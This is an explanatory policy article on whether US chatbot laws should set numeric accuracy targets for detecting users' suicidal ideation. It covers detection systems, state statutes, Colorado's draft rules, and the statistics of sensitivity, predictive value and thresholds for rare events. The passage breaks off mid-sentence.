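# Should Law Set Numeric Accuracy Targets for AI Detection of Self-Harm and Suicidal Crisis?

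## What does it mean to detect suicide risk in a chat, and what could a law demand?

Suicide-risk detection in chatbots is the automated search of conversations for signs that a user is thinking about suicide or self-harm. It lets the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, respond during the conversation. The usual response is a crisis referral, a message that points the user to a hotline, a text line or other human help. In the United States, that is mostly 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. Clinicians call thoughts of ending one's life suicidal ideation. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead but has no plan or intent to act, and active when they think of killing themselves.

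The legal question grew out of deaths such as Adam Raine's. He died by suicide at 16, and his parents say a chatbot guided him to the decision (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*). Bereaved families sued, and eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong (2026).

These laws generally require operators to detect suicidal expressions and refer the user to help, but they do not state how often the detection must be correct. Whether they should set such a requirement depends on what "correct" means, which is not obvious.

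### The path of one message

Suppose a user writes that they have been thinking about death lately, but doesn't mention a method or a time. They might want to discuss philosophy, they might have just been to a funeral, or they might be cautiously disclosing passive suicidal ideation. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a language model received a similar message, treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

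That model was relying on its own interpretation of the message, which is the earliest point at which detection can happen. With no separate alarm at this stage, the model that writes the reply either treats the message as a possible sign of distress or does not, which is visible in the reply. Operators influence this through training and standing instructions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards appropriate answers, and a "system prompt" that the model receives before every conversation.

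Many operators add a classifier, a smaller AI model that only sorts text into categories. Anthropic's classifier scans active conversations and flags possible suicidal ideation, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with helplines, regardless of what the chat model has written.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage detection system behind Ash, a mental-health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, where most of the research team work. First, a fast classifier converts the user's text into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything possibly relevant. The company tuned it to miss as little as possible. A slower language model then re-examines the flagged messages to filter out false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors the chat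 model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

The chat model and the classifier can disagree. One Ash user had created a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in that code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chat model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. The classifier can also trigger a banner over an otherwise ordinary conversation because someone mentions a suicidal period long past. In an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 in which the classifier had missed suicidal ideation or self-harm. The chat model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. Among the conversations clinicians reviewed, then, the classifier failed 80 times and the whole system failed three times. A law on "detection" would have to specify which count it means.

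A chatbot can also detect distress and still fail to respond well. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. A hotline message is the mildest response available. The operator can also change the reply itself. In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model that applies its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

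Some companies also alert people outside the chat, or plan to. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system finds a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact, and trained staff review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes similar alerts for parents of teenagers and acknowledges that some would be false alarms. At the time, the company was still working out when to call emergency services, for instance if a life seemed in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Constantin (2026), in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*, reported that Meta also planned to alert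 parents.

A single vague remark about death would probably get no further than the hotline message, if it got that far.

### Expression, current risk, future attempt

One possible target for a detector is an expression of suicidal ideation. Readers can judge whether a conversation contains one from the transcript alone, though they may disagree. The Ash audit suggests that trained readers mostly agree. Two psychologists gave the same label to 332 of 343 conversations, and a third settled the rest.

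A clinician judges a person's current risk by whether they have a plan, whether they intend to act on it and how soon. A clinician would normally ask about these things, and a chat transcript may not contain the answers. Anthropic's published protocol separates detecting expressions from assessing a person's risk. Its automated systems detect expressions, including those of a user who is worried about somebody else. When the company receives a report about a user another way, such as from a third party, the protocol calls for assessing how specific and imminent the risk is.

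When a chat takes place, nobody can label it by whether the user will go on to attempt suicide, and the operator will often never find out. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict an individual's intent to self-harm outside strictly clinical settings, and reports little consensus on which signals predict it best.

What counts as an error depends on what the detector is meant to detect. If a user writes that they would rather not be alive but never attempts suicide, flagging the message is correct for a detector meant to find such expressions and a false positive for one meant to predict attempts. If another user says nothing of the kind to the chatbot and later attempts suicide, failing to flag them is a miss for a detector meant to predict attempts. It is not an error for one meant to find expressions, because the chat contained none.

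The chatbot laws concern suicidal thoughts that users express in the chat. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) covers ideation "expressed by a user", and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a referral "if the user expresses" such thoughts. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) adds "intent", but operators are to look for it in the user's input. Detecting what users express is the most modest of the possible aims, but it is still worthwhile because the chat may be the only place where the thought appears. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

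Some laws and bills come close to requiring a judgement of risk. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when crisis indicators are repeated or severe, according to Tech Policy Press. A person or a system therefore has to judge severity. A California bill would require operators to act on "credible crisis expressions", which a California State Assembly analysis explains as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. What counts as an "expression" is also unclear. Hanson points out that statutes use "suicidal ideation" without defining it, so the remark about death might or might not qualify.

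### Counting flags against true cases

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires comparing its flags with a more trustworthy judgment of the same conversations. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 600 conversations drawn at random from their 20,000. Clinicians read them without knowing which ones the software had flagged. The study tested a language model used to audit stored conversations, which is separate from the classifier that runs live in the app. The researchers ran the model four times on each conversation and counted the conversation as flagged if at least three runs found suicidal ideation or self-harm.

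| | Clinicians found ideation or self-harm | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The basic measures all come from this table:

- Prevalence is the share of all conversations in which the risk is present: 6 of 600, or 1.0%.
- Sensitivity is the share of truly at-risk conversations that the detector flags: 6 of 6, or 100%. An at-risk conversation without a flag is a miss, and here there were none.
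- Specificity is the share of conversations without risk that the detector leaves alone: 589 of 594, or 99.2%. The other five are false positives.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that truly show risk: 6 of 11, or about 55%.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". A detector can be right about 99% of harmless conversations and still be wrong in nearly half of its flags. The perfect sensitivity was measured on only six cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, and the detector could still miss many.

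The team raised the threshold to three positive runs out of four after an earlier batch of 10,000 conversations produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. In that batch, a single positive run was enough to send a conversation towards review. The auditing model flagged 576 conversations, of which 318 had only one or two positive runs. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and usually more misses. The setting an operator picks is called its operating point.

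All these rates also depend on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message figure is a third of the user figure, despite its broader definition, because each user counts once however many messages they send, while every harmless message adds to the denominator.

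In a hypothetical week, 1,000 people use a chatbot, and each has five conversations of ten messages. One user expresses suicidal ideation in a single message. Another does so in four messages in each of three conversations. The detector misses the first user's message and catches one of the second user's messages in each of the three conversations. It also wrongly flags 50 messages, each from a different user who is not at risk.

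| Unit | Total | Truly at risk | Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Sensitivity | Wrongly flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User per week | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 1 | 50% | 50 | 95.0% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 4 | 0.08% | 3 | 75% | 50 | 99.0% |
| Message | 50,000 | 13 | 0.026% | 3 | 23% | 50 | 99.9% |

The same detector in the same week would pass a rule that demanded 70% sensitivity if the rule counted conversations, but fail if it counted users or messages. An operator free to choose the unit could make either kind of error, missed cases or false alarms, look small.

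The unit also affects what counts as a true case. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a previous conversation. A reviewer who saw only the remark about death might well label it "no risk", but might not give that label to the whole conversation.

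### What a law could demand

A numeric target is a legal requirement that a measured error rate meet a stated figure. A clause might require an operator to "flag at least 95% of conversations in which a user expresses suicidal ideation." This specifies that conversations are counted and suicidal ideation is to be detected, but it leaves open who decides which conversations are true cases and what sample is used to measure the rate. A detector could also reach 100% by flagging every conversation, so a workable version would need a second figure, such as a minimum specificity (the share of conversations without suicidal ideation that are correctly left unflagged).

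A reasonableness standard requires the operator to take the care that a reasonable operator would take, and a court or regulator decides case by case whether it did. A typical clause would be "The operator must take reasonable measures to detect suicidal ideation expressed by users." Error rates can be evidence, but no particular rate decides the outcome.

A process requirement is a duty to follow certain procedures, such as keeping a protocol, testing, record-keeping or audits, regardless of the resulting error rate. Such a clause might read: "The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services." Reporting duties are also process requirements. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. In the Ash table, that number would correspond to the 11 flags, but it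 wouldn't show that six were right and five wrong.

Suppose the remark about death really was passive ideation and the system missed it. Under the numeric target, the operator is liable only if its overall accuracy falls below the required percentage, so this miss alone is not a breach. Under the reasonableness standard, a case could rest on this miss alone, and the dispute would be over whether a careful operator would have caught such an indirect remark. Under the process requirement, the operator has complied if it had the protocol and followed it, even though the user got no help.

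Statutes mix these kinds of requirement. New York requires "a protocol to take reasonable efforts" for detecting suicidal ideation, which combines a procedure with a standard of care. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also requires a protocol, which must include "reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal expressions, and neither statute contains a percentage.

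## What do the chatbot laws now require?

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to a Tech Policy Press survey. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence to others. The survey lists no accuracy figure for any of the laws.

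Many chatbots fall outside these laws, most of which cover only bots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Every state except Hawaii exempts business tools and other narrow uses, though a video-game character loses California's exemption if it can discuss self-harm or mental health. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. An exempt product has no duty to detect self-harm or suicidal crisis, so the definition matters more to its users than any accuracy figure would.

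### The protocol

An operator without the protocol usually may not offer its chatbot in the state. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, requires an operator to keep its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

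That wording is mainly about what the chatbot writes, but it also implies a duty to detect. The protocol must include a crisis referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and an operator cannot respond to an expression it has not noticed. Among the operative sections, only the one on annual reports uses the word "detect".

SB 243 therefore requires a process, but it is unclear whether an operator with a published protocol violates the law when its system misses one user's plain statement of suicidal ideation. On one reading, the operator has complied because it maintains a protocol with a referral step. On a stricter reading, the miss is a violation because the statute requires a protocol that sends a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation. The stricter reading would amount to a numeric target of 100% sensitivity with no limit on false positives.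 The first reading fits the text better, since the operator's duty is to maintain a protocol, but the statute does not rule out the other.

The ambiguity could be expensive for operators because SB 243 allows a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation to sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees and an injunction. The act does not specify whether a violation is one missed message, one missed user or one day without a protocol. It also leaves duties under other laws in place, so an operator that complies with it can still face an ordinary negligence claim.

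### "Reasonable", "evidence-based" and "clinical"

The statutes differ most in the words they attach to the protocol.

| State | Wording or duty | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| New York | "a protocol to take reasonable efforts" | Process requirement with a reasonableness standard |
| Washington | A protocol with "reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal expressions | Process requirement with a reasonableness standard |
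| California | A protocol, "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and an annual report | Process requirement |
| Hawaii | A protocol and "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | Process requirement |
| Oregon | A protocol, with "clinical best practices and expertise" guiding further intervention | Process requirement tied to professional practice |
| Georgia | A protocol with escalation for repeated or severe crisis indicators | Process requirement |
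| Colorado | A protocol with escalation, an evidence-based method and an annual report with metrics | Process requirement that includes reporting results |
| Connecticut | A protocol, and a ban on offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions | Process requirement, plus a foreseeability test for minors |

At least three states require evidence-based methods. California's SB 243 requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." Colorado's act also uses the term, since the state's draft rules define it by reference to a section of that act. These texts don't match the account in Tech Policy Press, which identifies Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practice.

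California's provision is a single sentence. The chapter defines seven terms but not "evidence-based", and it doesn't specify how well a method must perform. An operator could therefore argue that a keyword filter has research behind it even if a published study found that the filter misses half of all suicidal expressions.

A reasonableness standard could produce different results for the same products. If competitors used much better detectors, a New York court might find that the keyword filter fell short of "reasonable efforts" despite the published study. A new classifier that outperformed everything else in the operator's own tests might easily count as reasonable, but it would be harder to defend as evidence-based because no one had published research on it.

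Oregon's "clinical best practices and expertise" standard applies to the "additional intervention" for a user who keeps expressing suicidal or self-harm ideation after receiving crisis resources. It does not make the requirements for initial detection stricter.

Connecticut also forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This rule depends more on what the product can foreseeably do than on the operator's effort. The harmful interactions include offering mental health services, outside tightly defined exceptions. An operator that wants its chatbot to do more for a distressed teenager than display a hotline number would have to consider whether that help counts as a mental health service.

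### What California dropped from SB 243

Earlier versions of SB 243 required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and to undergo independent audits, but the enacted version requires neither. Operators must report their yearly number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation and for prohibiting chatbot responses about it. The office will post data from the reports online.

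The number of detections can differ from the number of referrals. A system might detect suicidal ideation in ten messages from the same user but show the hotline banner only once. Neither count includes people whom the system missed. If an operator's referrals fell by a third from one year to the next, the report would not show whether the cause was fewer users, fewer users in distress, a higher threshold or a worse detector.

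The loss of the audits probably matters more. To find misses, someone has to read conversations that the detector did not flag, and an outside auditor could have done that. The enacted text puts nothing in the audits' place, however well they work in practice. It also limits the report to "only the information listed", which excludes even the total number of conversations. An operator could publish its error rates elsewhere, but the state cannot obtain them through this report.

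The change may also explain why the "evidence-based methods" sentence is hard to interpret. It is in the section on annual reports, where a rule about "measuring suicidal ideation" would make sense if operators had to report how much they found, but they now report referrals instead. An operator could argue that the sentence applies only to measurement for the report. A plaintiff could reply that it must apply to live detection, because otherwise it would have no effect.

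California enacted two more chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, so SB 243 is no longer its only chatbot law.

Colorado's bill changed in a similar way. The Colorado Sun reported that House Bill 26-1263, as introduced, would have required reports on how often chatbots flag self-harm. The enacted version also counts referrals. Unlike California's, it lets the attorney general decide what additional metrics to require. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, annual reports must include "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of an operator's safeguards and protocols.

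### Escalation

The escalation duties in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon make detection harder, because the system must recognise repetition as well as judge severity.

Colorado has gone furthest in defining the trigger. On 11 August 2026, its Department of Law filed a draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators" as signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk that either recur throughout a user's interactions with the service or reflect a heightened risk, as assessed with an evidence-based method.

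Signs can recur in separate conversations, so an operator needs a record that links them. For minors, this conflicts with another part of the draft, which requires default settings that stop the service from retaining information from earlier sessions. An exception resolves most of the conflict by letting operators keep data for the minimum time that a safety obligation requires, and the draft lists safeguarding a minor as an example.

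The first detector's errors also affect escalation. If a detector catches 70% of suicidal expressions, and each detection is independent, it will catch both expressions from a user who makes two only 49% of the time. About half of such users would therefore not be counted as repeated cases. In practice, the misses would probably cluster among people who write indirectly. More than 49% of users would then be counted as repeated cases, but the system might miss the indirect writers every time.

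### What Colorado would have operators measure

The Colorado draft comes closer to regulating accuracy than any of the statutes do. It defines an evidence-based method for measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm as one "validated through empirical research, scientifically tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity, and specificity". Reliability means that repeated measurements agree, and validity means that the method measures what it is supposed to.

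The definition does not require a good result from sensitivity testing, so a method that researchers had tested thoroughly and found to catch 40% of cases would appear to qualify.

The draft gives four examples of acceptable methods: the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, the ninth item of the Patient Health Questionnaire, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions and the SAFE-T protocol. These tools are designed for people who answer questions about themselves, but a detector reading a chat has only what the user chose to write. An operator could have its chatbot ask the screening questions. It could also have reviewers apply a scale's categories to transcripts, though the accuracy measured in clinics might not carry over. The list is not exhaustive, so a classifier with its own validation research could also qualify.

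Operators would use such a method to check their referrals for the annual report. Besides the number of referrals, they would have to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who actually showed suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. That share is the positive predictive value, if each referral counts as one flag.

Suppose two operators each report 1,000,000 conversations and 10,000 referrals, with at most one referral per conversation. If 60% of each operator's referrals are correct, each has made 6,000 correct referrals and 4,000 mistaken ones.

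| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (reported) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Referrals (reported) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of referrals that were correct (reported) | 60% | 60% |
| Truly at-risk conversations (not reported) | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| Misses (not reported) | 500 | 14,000 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 30% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The state could estimate specificity quite well from the reported figures, because nearly all conversations are harmless in either case, but it could not tell that Operator B misses 70% of at-risk conversations.

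Another part of the draft partly fills this gap by requiring operators to describe how they identify, measure and address failures, including failures to detect cases that require intervention under their own protocols. They must also provide "the specific efficacy and reliability metrics" they use, with the values over time. Missed cases could therefore appear in the report. But each operator would choose its own metrics, and its own protocol would determine which cases required intervention. If one operator reported sensitivity per conversation on real chats and another reported it per message on invented test cases, the department could not compare the two figures directly.

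The draft also calls for a detailed description of each protocol. Suggested topics include the thresholds for human review, how the operator treats ambiguous or implicit signs, and how it distinguishes real risk from figurative language. They also include any circumstance in which the system detects risk but provides no crisis resource and involves no human. The department could demand supporting records or a demonstration, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. But an operator could invoke the act's trade-secret limitation for its figures.

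An operator that already reports to California could submit the same report to Colorado, with an appendix covering Colorado's additional requirements. Since California's report leaves out the number of conversations and the accuracy of referrals, the appendix would contain most of the useful numbers. The first deadline looks like a drafting error because the August text requires a report by 1 July 2027 that covers the whole of 2027.

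The act sets no required level for any of these figures. An operator whose referrals were correct only 5% of the time would satisfy the reporting rule by reporting 5%. It is uncertain whether the attorney general could add a required level under the metrics clause alone, because that clause covers what operators report and does not mention a minimum level of performance. The office also has a more general power to make rules for administering the act.

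### A stricter rule for guessing age

The same draft sets an accuracy standard for estimating users' ages, but no similar standard for detecting suicide risk. An age-estimation method must be "reasonably effective at identifying users under age 18", and testing must show accuracy rates "in line with industry standard rates". The standard is not a fixed percentage, but an operator whose method performed much worse than its competitors' would fail to meet it.

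The reporting duties also differ. For age, operators must report the number and percentage of users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and vice versa. These figures cover both kinds of error, at least when the mistakes come to light. For suicide risk, the only required accuracy figure is for mistaken referrals.

One likely reason is that age estimation has an established standard. The draft accepts methods that satisfy the framework in ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance, but cites no such standard for detecting suicide risk in conversations. Documents can also confirm a user's age, whereas clinicians can disagree over whether a remark expresses suicidal ideation.

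In its explanatory statement, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, the Colorado Department of Law also states different aims for the age rules and the annual report. It wants the age rules to ensure accurate estimates while leaving operators flexibility, and the annual report requirements to support compliance without being too burdensome or duplicating other reports.

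The draft's rules on emotional dependence take a third approach. The act requires "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from simulating such dependence with minors, and the draft lists factors the department will consider, including whether the operator tests its safeguards with realistic scenarios, rechecks them after model updates and promptly fixes weaknesses. The draft applies similar factors to safeguards that keep sexual content from minors, but lists none for judging suicide detection.

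### The fight over Colorado's rules

The department began collecting informal comments before it wrote the draft. In July, NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, asked for "flexible compliance standards" and "objective chatbot safety criteria". These requests conflict on accuracy, because a fixed error rate would be objective but inflexible. *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189) and Chatbot Safety* (2026), a letter from the privacy non-profit FPF, asked the state to specify rules for crisis intervention protocols. The consumer groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wanted the rules to close loopholes in the legislation.

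An interim draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business federation. The Chamber welcomed several revisions but objected that the rules would still take effect on 1 January 2027. In a cover letter, the department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines.

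One of the Chamber's fallback proposals could affect how Colorado treats missed cases. If the department could not extend the deadline, the Chamber wanted it to write its enforcement policy into the rules and give companies a chance to correct violations. The proposed text would also clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance rather than isolated errors". A single missed user would then be unlikely to count as a repeated violation, though a detector that missed most at-risk users might if someone measured how many it missed.

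At the public hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other industry groups pressed the attorney general about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and its allies argued for stronger rules. The Chamber expected the final version only shortly before the effective date.

Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reported that parents in the group Blue Rising called in October for the legislature to strengthen the act in 2027. They had already objected to its wording when it was still a bill, and they consider phrases such as "reasonable measures" too weak.

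## What happens to error rates when the thing sought is rare?

A legislature that wanted to replace "reasonable measures" with a number might start with accuracy, the share of all conversations that a detector classifies correctly. Accuracy is almost useless for rare events. If 0.1% of conversations show suicide risk, a detector that never flags anyone is 99.9% accurate but misses every user at risk. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. Provost and Fawcett use the same proportions in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* and note that a trained classifier may struggle to beat the 99.9% accuracy of always guessing the common class.

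### One detector at two thresholds

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 show risk. Its detector scores each conversation and flags those that reach a threshold set by the operator. At a high threshold (point A), sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.9%. At a lower threshold (point B), they are 95% and 99%.

| | Never flag | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations found | 0 | 800 | 950 |
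| At-risk conversations missed | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| False positives | 0 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.88% | 99.00% |
| Positive predictive value | none, as there are no flags | 44% | 9% |

Accuracy falls as the detector finds more at-risk conversations. A law requiring 99.9% accuracy would accept the detector that never flags anyone and reject point A, which finds 800 of the 1,000.

The positive predictive value tells an operator how far to trust a flag. Two quantities determine it. Correct flags make up a share of all conversations equal to sensitivity × prevalence. False positives make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

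positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At point A, correct flags make up 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0008 of all conversations, and false positives make up 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The predictive value is 0.0008 / 0.001799, or 44%. At point B, the same calculation gives 0.00095 / 0.01094, or 9%.

Across 999,000 harmless conversations, lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99% raises the number of false positives from 999 to 9,990. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

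Moving from A to B finds 150 more at-risk conversations and adds 8,991 false positives, about 60 for each extra detection. Point B's overall ratio is much lower, about 10.5 false positives for each correct flag, because most of its correct flags are the easy ones that A already found.

### The same detector on another platform

On a mental-health app, more of the conversations might show risk. At a prevalence of 1%, a million conversations include 10,000 at-risk ones, and the same two thresholds give these results:

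| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations found | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| At-risk conversations missed | 2,000 | 500 |
| False positives | 990 | 9,900 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 49% |

The number of false positives hardly changes, since nearly all conversations are still harmless, but there are ten times as many true cases. Each extra detection therefore comes with about six false positives instead of 60. The results of the Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues, also at a prevalence of 1%, were close to point B.

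If a law required at least half of all flags to be correct, an operator using point A would pass on the mental-health app but fail on the general platform, because a smaller share of the platform's users are in distress. The operator could comply by raising the threshold, but would then miss more users in distress.

How high such a target should be also depends on what follows a flag. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic evaluation of suicide prediction in US primary care, which assumed a specificity of 95%. The evaluation found that safety planning plus a telephone call was cost-effective even if only 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the figure was 1.7%. A hotline banner is cheaper than either, so a predictive value of 9% is not necessarily too low.

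A test set with an unrealistic share of crisis messages can distort predictive value too. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which showed a mental-health crisis, and then projected the predictive values for more realistic prevalences. Most of the team work for Verily, which makes one of the detectors. "Crisis" here includes abuse, psychosis and several other dangers besides suicide and self-harm. The other two detectors, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, are general-purpose filters that do not cover all of these dangers.

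| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value in the test set (50% crises) | At 5% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.7% | 80.9% | 67.8% |
| Verily filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 14.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

On the test set, 99% of the Verily filter's flags were correct, but at a prevalence of 0.5%, 38% would be. An operator that could choose its own test set could therefore meet almost any target for predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, by including enough crises. At 1% prevalence, the OpenAI model would meet a 60% target even though it missed 58% of the crises, while the Verily filter, which missed 1%, would not.

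These projections hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes, but both can shift when the conversations change. Nelson and colleagues found that the Verily filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9% on a different set of messages. At 1% prevalence, that drop would cut its predictive value from 56% to 7%.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The predictive-value formula is simpler in odds. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and multiplying the odds before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. At point A, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.001 = 800. With a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds of risk are 1 to 999 before a flag and 800 to 999 after it, which is a probability of 44%, as before. Point B's ratio is only 95, so its flags are weaker evidence of risk.

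In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculated the likelihood ratios that suicide prediction tools need when the initial risk is low. To raise the estimated risk from 1% to 10%, a tool needs a ratio of 11. To raise it from 1% to 50%, it needs 99. By the same formula, a tool needs a ratio of 999 to raise the estimate from 0.1% to 50%. Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that prediction tools can achieve ratios as large as 99.

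The review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that algorithms flagged people who went on to self-harm or die by suicide at about 6 to 10 times the rate of people who did not. Among patients discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, about 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, 11% to 17% of such an algorithm's flags would be correct. In the general population, where the yearly suicide rate is about 0.01%, at most 0.1% would be correct.

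Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1954, when Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) reported on 4,800 people admitted to a veterans' hospital. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides or suicide attempts, but every effort to identify the specific individuals failed.

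Detecting what a user has expressed is much easier, because the evidence is in the text. In the simulated test, the Verily filter's likelihood ratio was above 120. But a detector that reliably finds suicidal ideation is not necessarily good at predicting deaths. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Of those who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day, about 10 in 3,000 died by suicide, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who had reported none. If a law counted a flag as correct only when the person later died by suicide, a detector that flagged exactly the people with near-daily thoughts would be wrong in about 2,990 of every 3,000 cases. A numeric target is therefore realistic only for detecting what users express.

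### The ROC curve

The ROC curve shows every threshold the operator could choose, including points A and B. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate (1 − specificity), and its vertical axis is sensitivity. Point A has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, and point B has 1% and 95%.

A detector that never flags is at the bottom left corner, and one that flags everything is at the top right. A perfect detector would be at the top left, finding every case with no false positives. Random guessing gives the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A typical curve rises steeply from the bottom left because the highest scores go mostly to the most obvious cases. It then flattens as the operator lowers the threshold and each additional case found brings more false positives.

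The best operating point depends on how much each kind of error costs. "Cost" here covers any harm, including distress, lost trust or a death, and not only money. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per conversation as:

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a false positive

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The gain in sensitivity reduces the cost of misses by prevalence × gain × cost of a miss. The rise in the false positive rate adds (1 − prevalence) × rise × cost of a false positive. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the saving exceeds the added cost. At the best point the two are equal, and rearranging that equality gives the slope of the curve there, the gain divided by the rise:

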